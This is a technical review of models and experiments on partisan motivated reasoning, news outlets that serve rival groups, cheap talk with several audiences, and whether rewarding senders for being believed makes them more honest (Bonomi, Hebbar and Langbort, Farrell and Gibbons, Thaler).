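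Researchers can also use signals of known reliability, so that they know how much a Bayesian should update. Thaler lists eight earlier experiments that compared reactions to good and bad news. Three found that people respond more to good news, and five did not. He thinks the effect is hard to detect in such designs because people generally underreact to signals. In *Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Musolff and Yanay (2025) returned to simple signals to study political beliefs. They used two estimation tasks and invited outsiders to forecast the results.

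Partisans also differ in what they know, so they can make different mistakes without any motive. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) compared this explanation with identity protection and concluded that differences in knowledge alone don't explain partisan errors about misinformation.

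### Distrust of a speaker who disagrees

A Receiver may also reject a message because of the Sender's other beliefs. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi 2024) tests this in experiments with about 6,500 US adults. In the main experiment, people first gave their own views on abortion. They then read a short argument for or against joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. Some read only this argument, while others also read a passage in which the same speaker took a strong position on abortion.

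The trade argument was much less persuasive when the speaker disagreed with the reader about abortion. Compared with the same argument presented alone, support for the agreement was 13 points lower after the argument for it and 20 points higher after the argument against it. Readers who saw the argument for the agreement from a speaker they disagreed with on abortion were about 11 points less supportive than people who had read nothing. When the speaker agreed with the reader about abortion, almost nothing changed.

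The loss remained when Bonomi described the speaker as unaffiliated with any party. It disappeared when readers believed the same two passages came from different speakers, so the mere mention of abortion wasn't the cause. A second experiment, which paired a tax reform with a ban on adoption by transgender people, found a smaller loss of 8 points. Disagreement about economics had little effect on moral views.

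Bonomi shows that the evidence doesn't fit easily with the obvious Bayesian explanation, which is that people trust the economic advice of those who share their values. A Bayesian who reads only the trade argument doesn't know the speaker's view of abortion, so her belief must be an average of what she would believe if he agreed with her and if he disagreed, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If learning that he disagrees lowers her trust, learning that he agrees must raise it.

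The expected rise can be estimated roughly, though Bonomi's paper does not do so. In a follow-up, about 40% of the people who made a guess thought that the speaker of the trade argument disagreed with them about abortion. If support for the trade agreement stands in for belief, a 20-point loss when the speaker disagrees with them about abortion should come with a gain of about 20 × 0.4/0.6, or 13 points, when the speaker agrees. Bonomi found a gain of less than 1 point. For the argument in favour, the same calculation predicts a gain of 8.5 points, and Bonomi found 2.4. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because more than four in five people already supported the trade agreement before reading any argument, which left little room for a rise.

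Bonomi accepts that a more elaborate Bayesian model could fit the data. For example, readers might decide that anyone who brings up abortion in an argument about trade is a campaigner and trust him less whichever side he takes, which could cancel the trust he gains from readers who agree with him. Bonomi prefers another explanation, in which moral conflict makes the reader see the speaker as a member of a rival group and his advice as that group's position. In his model, the reader then multiplies the odds that the advice is right by a factor below 1. The earlier models use the same odds factor, but here it applies only when there is moral conflict.

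### Strong evidence and careful thinkers

The fixed-shift and odds-factor models differ most when evidence is overwhelming, as it sometimes is in scandals. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, studied Partygate, the scandal over gatherings in British government buildings during the Covid lockdowns. A Partygate video came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, and ratings of the government's performance fell even among its own party's supporters. Onishi argues that partisans have little scope for motivated reasoning when both the evidence of serious misconduct and the party responsible are clear.

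The result counts against the idea that no evidence can change supporters' views. But a fall in the ratings is consistent with both models, so only the remaining gap between supporters and others could distinguish them.

In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's updated political beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose tempting answers are wrong. People who scored higher ended up closer to the benchmark, and there was little sign that they bent the evidence more towards their politics. This gives little support to the idea that clever people are better at explaining unwelcome evidence away. The same researchers have also criticised the usual study designs for failing to separate motives from priors.

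The answer may depend on the topic. In a survey experiment, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (*Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, 2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their own position. But higher ability increased motivated reasoning on some topics, and motivated reasoning was stronger on more complex topics. A complex question offers more ways to discount a fact, and perhaps only people with higher ability find them.

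### How large is the identity weight?

Thaler's result implies a value of about 1.25 for the odds factor used earlier. The gap in trust between friendly and unfriendly messages is about 0.45 in log-odds. In his model, loyalty raises trust in a friendly message and lowers trust in an unfriendly one by the same amount, so each accounts for about 0.23, and exp(0.23) is about 1.25. If the log-odds gap shrank in proportion to the percentage-point gap, the replication implies a factor of about 1.2 on the unchanged questions and 1.1 on the others.

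These factors are much smaller than the 3 in the earlier illustrations. In the example with five pieces of contrary evidence, applying a factor of 3 to each piece left the Receiver at 0.88. A factor of 1.25 leaves her at 0.09, close to the impartial reader's 0.03, so she still learns, though more slowly than she should. Only evidence with a likelihood ratio weaker than 1.25 to 1 would move her the wrong way.

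Bonomi's numbers imply a larger factor. About 84% of the people asked before reading any argument supported the trade agreement. Given the measured effects, support was about 37% after the argument against it alone, and about 57% when the speaker also disagreed with the reader about abortion. The odds of opposing the agreement, as the speaker advised, therefore fell from about 1.7 to 0.75, a factor of 2.3. With the argument in favour, the same disagreement lowered support from about 86% to 74%, which gives nearly the same factor. But these are shares of people backing a policy rather than individuals' probabilities, and some of the loss may be ordinary distrust, so it is safer to read 2.3 as an upper estimate of identity's effect there.

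Thaler's payments also allow a rough comparison of the identity weight with the accuracy weight, though this calculation is again not in the paper. With squared-error pay, a Receiver moves her answer by half the ratio of her identity weight to her accuracy weight, up for a friendly message and down for an unfriendly one. The gap between her answers to friendly and unfriendly messages therefore equals the ratio. It was 0.09 in the original experiment and between 0.035 and 0.07 in the replication, and it reached about 0.14 for the strongest partisans. A completely wrong answer cost a subject at most $1 in expected pay. If pay had been the only reason to be accurate, being certain of her party's favoured answer rather than the opposite would have been worth at most 9 cents to the average subject.

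Nine cents is more than the one cent that a false belief about climate policy cost the voter in Kahan's argument. If she weighed only those two sums, she would believe whatever suited her group, regardless of the evidence. Government supporters who marked their own side down after the Partygate video did not behave like that, so people must also care about being right for reasons other than pay or policy. Those reasons would have restrained Thaler's subjects too, so nine cents understates their identity weight. The ratio of identity weight to accuracy weight doesn't depend on whether pay was their only reason to be accurate, and it was below a tenth for a typical partisan judging a single message.

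## When can one source tell two rival groups the truth and be believed?

When a newspaper's readers are loyal to opposing political sides, news that pleases one side annoys the other. Hebbar and Langbort work out when such a newspaper can report the facts and keep both sides' trust, and what it does when it can't.

### One outlet, two readers

In Hebbar and Langbort's model, a politician belongs to group A or group B and is either corrupt or clean, with all four combinations equally likely. The Sender is a news outlet that knows both facts and publishes one of two verdicts, "corrupt" or "clean". Before it looks into any politician, it commits to a reporting rule and announces it. The rule sets the probability of a true verdict for each of the four combinations. Hebbar and Langbort call the sum of these probabilities the quality of information. If the sum is 4, the outlet always tells the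 truth. If it is 2, a reader who believes every verdict will be right half the time.

The Receivers are two readers, one from each group. Each sees the verdict, but not which group the politician belongs to, and concludes that he is corrupt or clean. She gains her accuracy weight *a* if she is right. She loses *s* × dI if she concludes that a politician from her own group is corrupt, and *s* × dO if she concludes that one from the other group is clean, where *s* is her identity weight. Both penalties apply whether or not her conclusion is correct.

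The outlet wants its readers to be right, but it earns nothing unless both readers believe both verdicts, because a reader who stops believing cancels her subscription. It therefore maximises quality subject to four trust constraints, one for each pairing of reader and verdict. *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) shows that when Receivers only want the truth, the corresponding constraint is that each message must be right at least as often as it is wrong. Hebbar and Langbort's constraints reduce to this when the identity weight is zero.

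### The condition for full truth

Suppose the outlet always tells the truth and a reader from group A sees the verdict "clean". The politician is certainly clean, and he is equally likely to come from either group. If she believes the verdict, she gains *a*, but half the time she has just thought well of a rival, so on average she gets *a* − *s*·dO/2. If she decides he is corrupt anyway, she is wrong, and half the time she has condemned one of her own, so she gets −*s*·dI/2. She believes the verdict if

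*s*(dO − dI) ≤ 2*a*.

For the verdict "corrupt", the two penalties swap, so the condition is *s*(dI − dO) ≤ 2*a*. If readers in both groups meet both conditions, the outlet can tell the whole truth.

Only the difference between two penalties matters: the one a reader suffers for believing a rival is clean and the one for believing an ally is corrupt. If they are equal, believing a "clean" verdict and rejecting it carry the same identity penalty, so she does best to believe whichever is more likely to be true. This holds however much weight she gives to identity, provided she doesn't know whose politician the story is about and the outlet covers both groups equally.

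Hebbar and Langbort assume that dO is at least as large as dI in both groups. They base this on research showing that hostile language about the other side drives engagement on social media, though they acknowledge that what people share is only indirect evidence of what they enjoy believing. If the order were reversed in both groups, the results would be the same with "clean" and "corrupt" swapped.

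### What the outlet does when full truth fails

When dO is larger than dI, readers readily believe "corrupt" verdicts but resist "clean" ones. Suppose group B's readers resist "clean" verdicts because too many of the politicians they clear belong to A. The outlet could make these verdicts more flattering to B by calling some of A's clean politicians corrupt, or by calling some of B's corrupt politicians clean. For a reader from B, each lie of the first kind raises the net gain from believing "clean" in proportion to *s*·dO − *a*, and each lie of the second kind in proportion to *s*·dI − *a*. Because dO exceeds dI and both lies reduce its accuracy equally, the outlet uses only the first kind. Hebbar and Langbort prove that it therefore reports every corrupt politician truthfully, and its only errors are false accusations.

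What remains is how often to clear the clean ones. Let *p* be the chance that the outlet calls a clean politician from A clean, and *q* the same chance for B. Weighting the gains and losses above by these chances gives a limit on the ratio *q*/*p* for each group. Readers from B believe "clean" only if the ratio is at least

(*s*·dO − *a*)/(*s*·dI + *a*), with B's weights and penalties,

and readers from A believe it only if the ratio is at most

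(*s*·dI + *a*)/(*s*·dO − *a*), with A's.

If *s*·dO is no larger than *a* in a group, that group sets no limit. Hebbar and Langbort's solution has six cases, which produce four outcomes. In the table, the floor is B's limit and the ceiling is A's.

| Floor and ceiling on *q*/*p* | What the outlet does | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Floor at most 1, ceiling at least 1 | Tells the truth about everyone | 4 |
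| Both above 1, floor below ceiling | Falsely accuses some of A's clean politicians | 3 + 1/floor |
| Both below 1, floor below ceiling | Falsely accuses some of B's clean politicians | 3 + ceiling |
| Floor above ceiling | Calls everyone corrupt | 2 |

In the last case, no informative reporting rule satisfies readers in both groups, so the outlet keeps them by calling every politician corrupt. Readers believe this even though they know the outlet says it about everybody, because they have no better information and, on balance, would rather all politicians were corrupt than have clean rivals.

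This can be sudden. For example, let dI be 1 for both groups and dO be 2 for A and 3.5 for B, as in Hebbar and Langbort's plots. Let each reader's two weights add up to 1. Group B has an identity weight of 0.6 and an accuracy weight of 0.4, so its floor is (2.1 − 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 1.7.

If A's identity weight is 0.52, its ceiling is 1/0.56, or about 1.79. The outlet sets *q* to 1 and *p* to 1/1.7, or about 0.59, which gives a quality of 3.59. Out of 100 politicians, 25 of each kind, it exposes all 50 corrupt ones and clears all 25 of B's clean ones. It clears about 15 of A's clean politicians and falsely accuses the other 10, so readers are right about 90 times in 100.

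If A's identity weight rises to 0.54, its ceiling falls to 1/0.62, or about 1.61. That is below B's floor of 1.7, so quality drops to 2. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.53.

Readers from A would have believed the full truth in both cases. Their condition, *s*(dO − dI) ≤ 2*a*, holds easily at 0.54, since 0.54 ≤ 0.92. But they won't accept the slanted reporting that readers from B insist on. An outlet that served only A could tell the whole truth, and one that served only B could reach 3.59, but one that has to keep both groups can tell them nothing. Whether separate outlets would serve readers better is a question about competition.

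The formulas also imply a result that Hebbar and Langbort do not state. If the two groups have identical weights and penalties, B's floor is one divided by A's ceiling, so the range between them either contains 1 or is empty. Two equally loyal rival groups therefore get either the full truth or nothing, and partial slant is possible only when one group is more loyal than the other.

### Two remarks the formulas don't support

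Hebbar and Langbort state that quality falls as identity weights rise and rises as accuracy weights do. This matches their formulas, although quality stays constant over some ranges. They also state that quality rises as the gap between dO and dI widens, but this has the wrong sign, because a wider gap makes the truth condition harder to meet. Raising dO or lowering dI also raises B's floor and lowers A's ceiling, which leaves the outlet less room. In the example with A's identity weight at 0.52, if only B's dO varies, the outlet tells the full truth when dO is 2, but quality is 3.59 when dO is 3.5 and 2 when dO is 4.

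Hebbar and Langbort also conclude from their plots that good information reaches both groups if one of them cares enough about accuracy, so campaigns to make people think about accuracy could target a single group. This is partly right, as the following cases show.

| A's identity weight | B's identity weight | Floor | Ceiling | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 1.79 | 3.59 |
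| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.70 | none | 3.59 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.05 | none | 3.33 |
| 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 1.61 | 4 |

A small rise in A's concern for accuracy prevents the collapse, but any further rise has no effect, because A's readers never needed the slant. With these penalties, B's floor can't exceed 3.5 however loyal its readers become, so an identity weight of 3/7 or less in A rules out collapse, though not distortion. To reach full truth, a campaign has to lower B's identity weight to 4/9, but no further. A campaign could easily target the wrong group, because the false accusations are about A's politicians even though B's loyalty causes them.

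### When the story names the party

The model's strangest feature is that readers don't know which group's politician a story is about, although newspapers usually tell them. The model fits readers who decide once whether to trust an outlet's verdicts and apply that decision to every story, as some subscribers may do. Readers who judge each story separately face a different problem, which Hebbar and Langbort do not cover. The steps below extend their model.

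Suppose the outlet truthfully reports that a named politician from B is clean. A reader from A who believes it gets *a* − *s*·dO. If she rejects it she gets nothing, and she pays no identity penalty either, because no politician from her own group is involved. For the report that a politician from A is corrupt, the same comparison is between *a* − *s*·dI and nothing. She therefore believes every truthful report only if

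*s* × (the larger of dO and dI) ≤ *a*.

Because nothing cancels any more, with the penalties used above the highest identity weight at which readers believe the full truth halves, from 2/3 to 1/3 for A's readers and from 4/9 to 2/9 for B's.

Slanting doesn't help either. If *s*·dO is larger than *a*, a reader from A rejects "clean" about a politician from B even when she is certain it is true, so no change in the reporting rule can make her accept it. The outlet could instead call all of B's politicians corrupt, but that verdict would carry no information and B's own readers would reject it. If either group fails the condition, the outlet can't keep both groups.

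Between the anonymous case and the named one lies a scale. If a share β of the clean politicians the outlet covers come from the other group, and it tells the truth about all of them, a reader believes "clean" when

*s*(β·dO − (1 − β)·dI) ≤ *a*.

Setting β to 1/2 gives Hebbar and Langbort's condition, and setting it to 1 gives the condition for a named rival. So an outlet whose readers judge it as a whole can choose which stories to cover instead of lying. In the example where A's identity weight is 0.52, the outlet could always tell the truth and be believed by both groups, but only if between about 36% and 37% of the clean politicians it covered came from A. If the share were larger, B's readers would stop believing "clean", and if it were smaller, A's readers would.

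The stricter condition may be easy to meet in practice. Thaler's experiments put the ratio of identity weight to accuracy weight below 0.1 for a typical partisan judging a single message. If that figure carried over to named politicians, which is a rough assumption, readers would be far below the limit of 1. By the earlier formula for the standard of proof, a ratio of 0.09 raises how probable an unwelcome report must be before a reader believes it only from 0.5 to 0.545.

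A group that thinks the outlet is less likely than that to be right will still reject its reports, but mainly out of doubt about the outlet rather than loyalty. Hebbar and Langbort leave out this doubt by assuming that readers know the reporting rule exactly. In Cheng and Hsiaw's model of uncertain Sender types, two groups that start with different views of a source's honesty can keep those views no matter how much the source publishes.

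### All-or-nothing trust

The outlet in Hebbar and Langbort's model gets a payoff of zero if either group disbelieves even one verdict, so it would rather be uninformative than lose B's trust. If it cared only about how often its readers were right on average, whether or not they trusted it, it could tell the truth at the point of collapse, where A's identity weight is 0.54. Readers from A would believe every verdict and always be right. Readers from B would believe "corrupt" and reject "clean", so they would think everyone corrupt and be right half the time. Average accuracy would be 75%, compared with 50% when the outlet calls everyone corrupt.

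When A's identity weight is 0.52, the slanted rule does better because it gets both groups to 90%. So a public-spirited outlet might reasonably slant its reports to keep a reluctant group, but only if the reports are still worth reading.

People can also distrust a speaker only partly. In Bonomi's experiments, people who rejected a speaker's views on abortion still moved towards his advice when he argued against a trade agreement, though less than people who hadn't heard those views. In the model, trust collapses suddenly. A gradual loss should leave the direction of the effects unchanged, but exact switching points such as 0.53 should not be taken literally.

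The outlet also has to know the floor and ceiling set by its readers' weights and penalties. In Hebbar and Langbort's procedure, the outlet announces a trial reporting rule, asks readers whether they would believe it, and halves the range of possible values after each answer. In one example, this took 21 steps to estimate a floor of 1.024 and a ceiling of 2.855, when the true values were 1.025 and 2.857. It can't recover the separate weights and penalties, but the outlet doesn't need them. The procedure assumes that readers answer honestly and without error, but people have some reason to say they would believe a fair newspaper even if they wouldn't.

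### Committing to a slant

The outlet in the model announces its rule and can't depart from it. Hebbar and Langbort justify this assumption by arguing that an openly partisan news agency that suddenly changed its style would lose credibility with its readers.

Where full truth works, the result doesn't depend on the assumption that the outlet can commit to a reporting policy. The outlet wants its readers to be right, and they believe what it says, so once it learns the facts it has no reason to lie. Where the outlet slants, the result does depend on commitment. An outlet that has promised to accuse 41% of A's clean politicians falsely, and then finds a clean one, would rather call him clean, because its readers would believe it and be right. Readers from B foresee that the outlet will clear all of A's clean politicians, so they stop believing the word "clean". They would trust the outlet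 only if they could rely on it to accuse a fixed share of those politicians falsely, so without commitment quality falls from 3.59 to 2.

A newsroom might achieve this through its hiring or choice of editor, which are hard to change from one story to the next. It is less plausible that a newsroom that sincerely wanted its readers to have accurate beliefs would do this on purpose.

### Speakers who would rather lie

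Unlike Hebbar and Langbort's outlet, many speakers can't commit and don't care whether anyone is right. A mixed audience can help them. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a Sender who knows which of two states holds and talks to two Receivers, each of whom wants to match her action to the state. The Sender's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each Receiver.

In their example, a politician has liberal and conservative constituents. Suppose he is secretly either a liberal or a conservative, and he values the support of the group he agrees with at 3 and the other group's support at 1. Each group supports him if it believes he is on its side. In private he tells each group that he is on its side, so neither learns anything. In public he can claim only one side. A liberal gets 3 by telling the truth and 1 by claiming to be conservative, so he tells the truth.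 A conservative does too, for the same reason.

Suppose a Sender gains *v* when the first audience believes the true state rather than the false one, and *w* when the second audience does. Either gain can be negative. In private, he tells an audience the truth only if his gain from that audience is at least zero in both states. In public, he tells the truth if *v* + *w* is at least zero in both states. A Sender who would be honest with each audience separately is therefore also honest with both together, but the reverse need not hold. Farrell and Gibbons use the term mutual discipline for the case where he would be honest with neither audience in private but is honest with both in public.

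The sum can also discourage honesty. In another of their examples, a firm can talk credibly to investors but would always tell a potential competitor that the market is not worth entering. If the firm cares more about investors, the competitor can also learn from its public statements. If it cares more about keeping the competitor out, its public statements inform neither audience, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

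Even when both groups would believe the Sender if he told the truth publicly, he may prefer to say nothing. Suppose each group will support a politician unless it learns that he is on the other side. Staying vague keeps both groups and gives him a payoff of 4, while telling the truth gives him 3, because the opposing group would believe him and withdraw its support. Farrell and Gibbons show that this can happen when, without any information, the two audiences would act as if they believed in different states.

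*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested these predictions on 48 Princeton students, who played for money. In the game with mutual discipline, Senders told the truth 43% of the time to one Receiver in private and 63% of the time to the other, where 50% means the message carries no information. When they addressed both Receivers at once, they told the truth 94% of the time.

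Receivers understood the situation less well. In a game of one-sided discipline, the Sender gained 25 points if the first Receiver guessed the state correctly and 15 points if the second guessed wrongly. The truth was therefore his best public message, and Senders told it 92% of the time, but the second Receivers acted on it only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think these Receivers considered their own conflict with the Sender and ignored the other Receiver. Such mistakes became rarer with practice, but they matter for rival political groups because a partisan who knows that a speaker dislikes her side may not consider who else is listening and what the speaker would lose by lying to them.

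Habu (2023), in *Essays on Strategic Communication*, extends the argument to larger audiences and to Senders who want only votes. A candidate's true priority is one of three issues, each equally likely. Three voters each care about a different issue, and each votes for her if the probability that she shares his priority exceeds some threshold above 1/2. In private she would promise every voter whatever he wanted to hear, so none of them believes her. Any priority she names in public wins exactly one vote, so she gains nothing by lying and the voters can believe her.

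The more sceptical the voters, the more varied the audience needs to be. Habu proves that as the confidence voters require approaches certainty, the candidate can win votes from a group only if it contains supporters of every possible priority. With less sceptical voters, the candidate can do better by splitting them into several smaller mixed groups. Habu also notes that a mixed audience helps only because the candidate cannot commit to an announced rule. A candidate whom voters already trusted to follow such a rule would do best by talking to each of them alone. Hebbar and Langbort's outlet can commit, so a second group of readers can only add constraints.

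The Receivers in Farrell and Gibbons's and Habu's models want only to be right about the Sender. The papers don't include loyalty, but the models' thresholds make it easy to add, because an identity penalty raises a Receiver's standard of proof for an unwelcome claim. Once the penalty exceeds the weight she puts on accuracy, no evidence can meet that standard, and this is when Hebbar and Langbort's readers reject a truthful report about a named politician.

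Someone with such a standard also stops giving the speaker a reason to be honest. Farrell and Gibbons remark that if one audience would act the same way whatever it believed, there is in effect only one audience. Suppose that in Habu's example the third voter would never support the candidate. A candidate who shares that voter's priority now gets no votes for saying so and one vote for claiming either of the others. If she splits her lies evenly between them, each of the two remaining claims is true two times in three. Voters with a threshold below 2/3 still believe them, but more sceptical voters no longer believe anything she says. The third voter's loyalty then deprives the other two of information, although they had no stake in the quarrel.

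## Does rewarding senders for being believed make them honest?

Farrell and Gibbons's politician tells the truth because of who else is listening. A platform or an employer could more directly reward speakers when people believe them. Facebook moved in this direction in 2015, when it let users report news as false, and by 2018 it was giving users credibility scores. Thaler examined such rewards in a model and two experiments, and found that Senders who earned more when Receivers believed them lied more often. The rewards would seem to encourage honesty if audiences want the truth, because those audiences should believe liars less.

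### A reward for being believed

In Thaler's game the state is either high or low, and only the Sender knows which. He announces "high" or "low", and the Receiver gives a rating *a* between 0 and 1, which is her probability that he told the truth. He earns *g* × *a*, where *g* is the size of the reward for being believed, plus *t* if he told the truth, where *t* represents his taste for honesty. She loses the square of her error, so her best choice is to report exactly what she believes.

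Suppose first that she is Bayesian. If he always tells the truth, she rates every message at 1. A lie would then earn him *g* and the truth *g* + *t*, so he has no reason to lie. This truthful equilibrium exists no matter how large the reward is.

But the reward does nothing to sustain honesty. A Receiver who trusts the Sender rates a lie as highly as the truth, so *g* cancels out and only *t* keeps him honest. A large reward can even do harm by making possible another equilibrium, in which he always says "high". If she treats "low" as a certain lie, a Sender who truthfully says "low" gets only *t*, while "high" gets him *g* times the prior probability of the high state. With a prior of 1/2, this pooling equilibrium exists when *g* is at least twice *t*.

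Now let "high" be the answer that suits the Receiver's group. She gains *L* × *a* from rating "high" as true and *L* × (1 − *a*) from rating "low" as false. This is the fixed-shift model from earlier, with *L* in place of λ, so loyalty raises her rating of "high" and lowers her rating of "low" by *L*/2 each, within the limits of 0 and 1. If she expects the truth, she rates "high" at 1, the maximum, and "low" at 1 − *L*/2.

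In the high state the Sender still tells the truth, which is also the popular answer. In the low state the truth earns him *t* + *g*(1 − *L*/2) and the lie earns him *g*. He tells the truth only if

*t*/*g* ≥ *L*/2.

Suppose *L* = 0.4, so that she rates a trusted but unwelcome message at 0.8, and *t* = 1. With a reward of 4, he gets 1 + 3.2 = 4.2 from telling the truth and 4 from lying, so he is honest. With a reward of 6, he gets 1 + 4.8 = 5.8 from telling the truth and 6 from lying, so he lies. He switches at a reward of 5, above which no truthful equilibrium exists.

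Messages can still carry some information beyond this point, according to a further calculation that isn't in Thaler's paper. With a reward of 6 and a prior of 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which the Sender always reports the high state truthfully and lies about the low state 30% of the time. "High" is then true 77% of the time, but the Receiver's loyalty raises her rating of it to 0.97. "Low" is always true, but she rates it at 0.8. The gap of 1/6 between the two ratings exactly offsets the Sender's taste for honesty, so he is indifferent between lying and telling the truth about the low state. In this type of equilibrium, he lies about the low state at most two-thirds of the time, however large the reward. There is also an equilibrium in which he always says "high".

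In general, the Sender lies about bad news if the gap between the two ratings is larger than *t*/*g*. When the Receiver trusts him completely, the gap is only *L*/2, because her rating of good news has reached its ceiling. If she thinks that one message in five is false, she rates good news at 1 and bad news at 0.6. The gap doubles to 0.4, and a reward of 2.5 is enough to tempt him. Honest Senders therefore have more reason to lie when their audience suspects them.

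### When each side misjudges the other

Thaler also lets the two players disagree about how large *L* is. Psychologists have found that people tend to think they are less biased than others, so he assumes that the Receiver's estimate of her own bias is lower than the Sender's estimate of it. She also assumes that everyone shares her estimate, and the Sender knows she assumes this.

Suppose the reward is 4 and *t* is 1, and the receiver thinks *L* is 0.4 while the sender thinks it is 0.6. She calculates that he would do worse by lying, so she expects the truth. He expects her to rate bad news at 0.7, which would give him 3.8 for telling the truth and 4 for lying, so he says "high" in both states. She rates the message at 1, although with a prior of 1/2 it is false half the time. She doesn't discount it because she doesn't realise how biased he believes her to be.

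He may be wrong about her. If her own estimate is correct, he would have earned 4.2 by telling the truth, so his misjudgement lowers his earnings too.

Thaler uses this to make predictions for an experiment. A moderate reward should make Senders less truthful without changing Receivers' ratings. Receivers should trust welcome messages more, even though those messages are false more often. Without a reward, Senders should ignore the Receiver's party.

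### If loyalty multiplies the odds

Thaler's truth condition depends on the fixed shift, and the result changes if loyalty instead multiplies the Receiver's odds. The following steps are not in Thaler's paper.

An odds factor has no effect on conclusive evidence, so a Receiver who fully trusts the Sender rates both messages at 1. Because the ratings are equal, no reward for being believed, however large, gives the Sender a reason to lie.

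Now suppose she thinks any message has a 5% chance of being false, perhaps because some Senders are careless or have their own loyalties. Her odds that a message is true are 19 to 1. With an odds factor of 3, loyalty raises them to 57 for good news and lowers them to 6.3 for bad news, so her ratings are about 0.98 and 0.86. The gap is 0.12, and a Sender lies if the reward is more than about 8.4 times *t*. If she thinks the chance is 10%, the gap rises to 0.21, and a Sender lies if the reward is more than about 4.7 times *t*.

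So the two models disagree only about a perfectly trusted Sender, and few Senders are perfectly trusted. The size of the factor matters more. With a factor of 1.25, roughly what *The Fake News Effect* implies, a 5% doubt produces a gap of only 0.02, so the reward would have to be nearly 50 times *t* to make the Sender lie.

The temptation exists only if the Receiver also doubts unwelcome messages. If she thought that Senders lied only to please her, she would treat bad news as conclusive, and the odds factor could not change her belief. She must therefore think that some Senders, such as partisans of the other side, would send her false bad news.

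### The first experiment

In September 2021, Thaler recruited 750 Americans who regularly used social media, half Democrats and half Republicans, including those who leaned towards a party. He made 375 of them Senders and 375 Receivers. The political topics included the effect of gun reform on homicides, wages and unemployment under Trump, racial discrimination in the labour market and whether Covid restrictions stopped the spread of the disease. Thaler expected Democrats and Republicans to want different answers on each topic. He added neutral questions for comparison.

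One question gave the rate of violent felonies in Texas, 213 per 100,000 US citizens, and asked whether the rate for undocumented immigrants was higher or lower. Receivers first gave a probability for each answer. On average, Republicans gave "higher" a probability of 56%, and Democrats gave it 35%. The Sender then learned the correct answer and chose which answer to send for each of the 11 priors that a Receiver could report, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Finally, the Receiver rated how likely each message was to be true.

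Thaler randomly varied what Senders earned and what they knew. One group earned points equal to the Receiver's rating, and another earned nothing from their messages. Senders learned the Receiver's party only some of the time. Receivers knew how their Sender was paid, and everybody had practised both roles.

Senders who earned nothing sent a false message 21% of the time, regardless of the Receiver's party. Rewarding Senders for being believed raised that share by 7.3 percentage points (standard error 2.5), or about a third, and by 10.7 points when the false answer suited the Receiver's party. Among rewarded Senders, a false message was 7.1 points more likely (standard error 3.2) when it suited the Receiver's party than when the truth did, comparing Receivers who had stated the same prior.

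Unpaid Senders did not pander, which rules out kindness and simply noticing the party label as explanations for why paid Senders did. Unpaid Senders instead sent more false messages when the false answer suited their own party. This tendency nearly disappeared among Senders who were rewarded for being believed.

Only part of the 7.3-point harm from rewarding belief depends on motivated reasoning. Paid Senders responded even more to the Receiver's stated prior than to her party. Moving her prior from certainty in the truth to certainty in the false answer raised the chance of a lie by about 25 points, compared with about 6 points for unpaid Senders. The party effect was as large as the effect of a 29-point change in her prior. Even a Receiver with no party feeling may doubt a message that contradicts what she already thinks, so a Sender who wants to be believed has a reason to repeat her opinion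 back to her.

### Why Receivers did not adjust

Receivers rated messages from paid Senders 0.3 points higher than those from unpaid ones (standard error 1.2), although the paid Senders lied considerably more. Even for messages where the reward did the most harm, ratings fell by only about 1 point. Receivers did rate messages from their own party's supporters 6 points higher, which was roughly right because Senders told the truth to their own side about 5 points more often. But Receivers missed the effect of the money, both in their ratings and in their survey answers about how Senders behave.

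However, Receivers trusted paid Senders too little on average. They rated messages that suited their party as 60% likely to be true and other messages as 49% likely, when about 70% were true. They trusted unpaid Senders, who were truthful 79% of the time, much too little. The equilibrium in which the Receiver takes every message at face value describes how Receivers responded to the reward, but not how much they trusted the messages.

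The gap between 60% and 49% corresponds to an odds factor of about 1.26, nearly the same as the estimate in *The Fake News Effect*. The true factor should be smaller here, because part of the gap comes from Receivers' priors, which favoured their own party's answers.

Senders expected a far larger bias than Receivers showed. When Thaler asked them to predict the ratings of Receivers with a prior of 50%, they predicted a gap of 30 points, but the actual gap was about 11. A Sender who valued honesty at a fifth of the full reward would have lied if he expected the larger gap and told the truth if he knew the actual one. So some of the lying may come from a mistaken belief about other people, which Thaler suggests correcting.

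### Betting on somebody else's bias

In the first experiment, a Sender might also have pandered because he thought Receivers expected Senders to slant against them, which would make friendly news more credible to a perfectly rational Receiver. Thaler's additional experiment, which he ran a few months earlier, removes this possibility by replacing the Sender's message with a computer's.

He first gave 50 Receivers a version of the test from *The Fake News Effect*, in which a Bayesian has no reason to trust one message more than the other. This time each Receiver saw both messages, one placing the answer above her own median guess and one placing it below, and said which was more likely to be true. On political topics, Receivers chose the message that suited their party 38% of the time, chose the other 29% of the time, and called them equally likely 32% of the time.

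Another 500 people, the Senders, then saw the right answer and a Receiver's guess, and picked one of the two messages. The Receiver never saw their choice. Senders with the reward earned 100 points if the Receiver had judged their chosen message more likely, 50 if she had called it a tie and nothing otherwise. Their earnings therefore depended on predicting her bias. Thaler used only guesses that both a Democrat and a Republican had made, so the Sender could learn nothing about the Receiver's guess from her party.

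Senders with the reward were 14.5 percentage points more likely (standard error 4.5) to pick the false message when it suited the Receiver's party than when the truth did. Party again made no difference to Senders without the reward. Thaler puts the overall effect of the reward on false choices at 8.5 points in the paper's introduction and 7.8 in its main regression, both close to the result of the first experiment. Sending the friendly message was the better choice, since it earned about 55 points on average and the unfriendly one about 45. This time Senders predicted a gap of 12.5 points in Receivers' judgements and the actual gap was 9, so they overestimated the bias much less than in the first experiment, if at all.

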